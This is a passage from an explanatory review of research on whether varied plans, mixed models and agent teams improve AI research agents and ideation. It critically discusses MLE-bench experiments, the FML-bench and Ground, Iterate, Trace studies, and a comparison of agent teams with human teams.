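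This count measures variety across repeated runs, not novelty compared with earlier work. The link remained after controlling for differences in the two models' general ability and size, for a shared family and tokenizer (the program that splits text into units), and for pairs of identical models. But Potter and colleagues couldn't change a model's representations while holding everything else fixed, so an unmeasured feature of training could explain both the similarity and the outcome.

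In the 2026 proposal study by Chen and colleagues, mixing models made the interdisciplinary teams' proposals less alike but did not change the ranking of team types. Using different models therefore did not cancel the effect of giving every interdisciplinary team the same three disciplines.

The position paper *Against Homogeneous Consensus* argues that discovery requires lasting disagreement between agents. It proposes pairing a Proposer agent that favours the consensus with a Challenger agent that tries to refute it. In an illustrative simulation on the causes of Alzheimer's disease, the pair raised the hypothesis that infection plays a part, which consensus-seeking agents had ignored.

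A single chosen example can't show that the method works. A Challenger has to object even when the consensus is right, so it will also produce bad objections. The proposal needs a test that counts both good and bad objections, ideally on questions that later research has settled.

### Varied plans and working code

Machine-learning competitions offer such a check, because each plan can be judged by how good its predictions are. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each run, an agent reads the task, drafts up to five plans, writes and runs the code for them, and improves the results. It earns a medal if its final score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors.

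Variety was measured as the Shannon entropy of the types of machine-learning model in an agent's early plans. An agent that always plans decision trees scores low, and one that also tries several kinds of neural network scores higher. This score had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of runs that won a medal.

The correlation probably overstates the benefit of variety, because a stronger language model may both generate more options and write better code. The six models formed two clusters. OpenAI's o3 and its two open models planned an average of 3.5 different types and won more medals than the other three, which averaged 2.8.

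Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single language model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the tasks. The normal prompts encouraged varied plans, and the altered prompts asked for similar ones. The share of tasks on which the agents tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. They tested two agent programs, which search for solutions in different ways:

| Agent program | Medal rate, normal prompts | Medal rate, similar plans |
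|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

About half the drop came from two competitions that involve converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar plans kept trying the same large language model, T5, and ran out of time. The agents with varied plans sometimes made the same mistake but had other plans to fall back on.

Varied plans help here because the agent can run its code and see which plan works. If three plans each have a 30% chance of success and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 65.7%, compared with 30% for three versions of the same plan that succeed or fail together. A majority vote among three independent answers, each with a 30% chance of being right, would be right only 21.6% of the time. Variety helps far more when a test can identify the successful attempt, as on Hong and Page's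 ring, where the solvers know the value of every point.

However, the altered prompts changed more than variety. They also dropped the normal prompts' instruction to start with a simple plan and then propose more complex ones. A simple plan is easier to implement, so some of the loss may come from having no easy option. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt could have side effects.

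The size of the loss also depends on the measure. The agents were rated with Elo scores, which are used in chess to estimate the chance of winning a match. The greedy program's rating fell by only 6 points, from 1,004 to 998, which implies that the normal version would beat the altered one about 51% of the time. The tree-search program's rating fell by 35 points, which implies a win rate of about 55% for the normal version. The experiment gives good evidence that forcing an agent to repeat itself does harm, mainly by leaving it without a fallback, but it doesn't show that adding variety beyond the normal prompts would help.

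Each run also used only one language model, so the study provides no direct evidence about mixed-model teams. The instructions produced the varied plans, much as some personas in earlier sections produced more varied ideas.

*FML-bench* (2025), another set of machine-learning research tasks, similarly reports that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to get better results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the AI Scientist system had a diversity score of 20.9, compared with 18.4 for AIDE, and achieved more of the best results. The comparison is between whole systems, which also differ in many other ways.

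Feasibility may matter as much as variety. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared systems that propose research ideas, using one shared agent to run the experiments for all of them. The paper's own system had the highest win rate among the AI methods on both sets of tasks. Its ideas were not significantly more novel in method than those of an established rival, but scored higher on feasibility. That fits the text-conversion failures on MLE-bench, where an agent's plan was useless if the agent couldn't implement it.

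### Agent teams against human teams

Blind human ratings are a weaker check than testing whether code works, but they suit open-ended ideas better. Hu and colleagues compared agent teams with 114 human teams of three or six people, recruited mainly through university mailing lists. Each human team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one creative solution to a problem. The six problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

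The raters scored each idea for novelty and usefulness, and creativity was the product of the two scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Agent teams averaged 0.297 for creativity and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an agent team's idea would score higher than a human team's in about 86% of random pairs. Almost all of the difference came from novelty (0.532 against 0.309), while usefulness was nearly the same (0.583 against 0.569).

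The agents' advantage also held among the best ideas. The cutoff for the top 5% was a score of 0.47 for agent ideas and 0.31 for human ideas. Comparing these cutoffs is fairer than comparing each group's single best idea, because the agents produced 4,541 ideas and the people 341, and a larger set is more likely to contain an exceptional one.

Most of the agents' lead over the human teams doesn't come from teamwork. Single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, far above the human teams. The best team setting for each model added only 0.04 to 0.06. Hu and colleagues chose that setting after seeing the results, so this gain may be slightly too high.

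The model and the discussion format mattered more than personas and team size, neither of which raised creativity. The format made much less difference with o3 than with GPT-4.1, and the least when o3 ran at high reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do internally some of what other models do through discussion. If so, the benefit of organizing agents into teams may shrink as models improve.

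One of the four model settings was a mixed team of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The main comparison pools these teams with the same-model ones, so the figure of 1.50 is not evidence that mixing models helps.

Most of the human participants were students or job-seekers, not experts on the problems, and they had a few minutes to talk, while the agents could draw on everything in their training. GPT-4.1 also rewrote every idea to about 100 words in the same style before the raters read it, which hid the source of each idea but could have changed some ideas more than others. The result shows that agent teams can outdo quick brainstorming by non-specialists, but not how they would compare with a research group that has worked on a problem for months.
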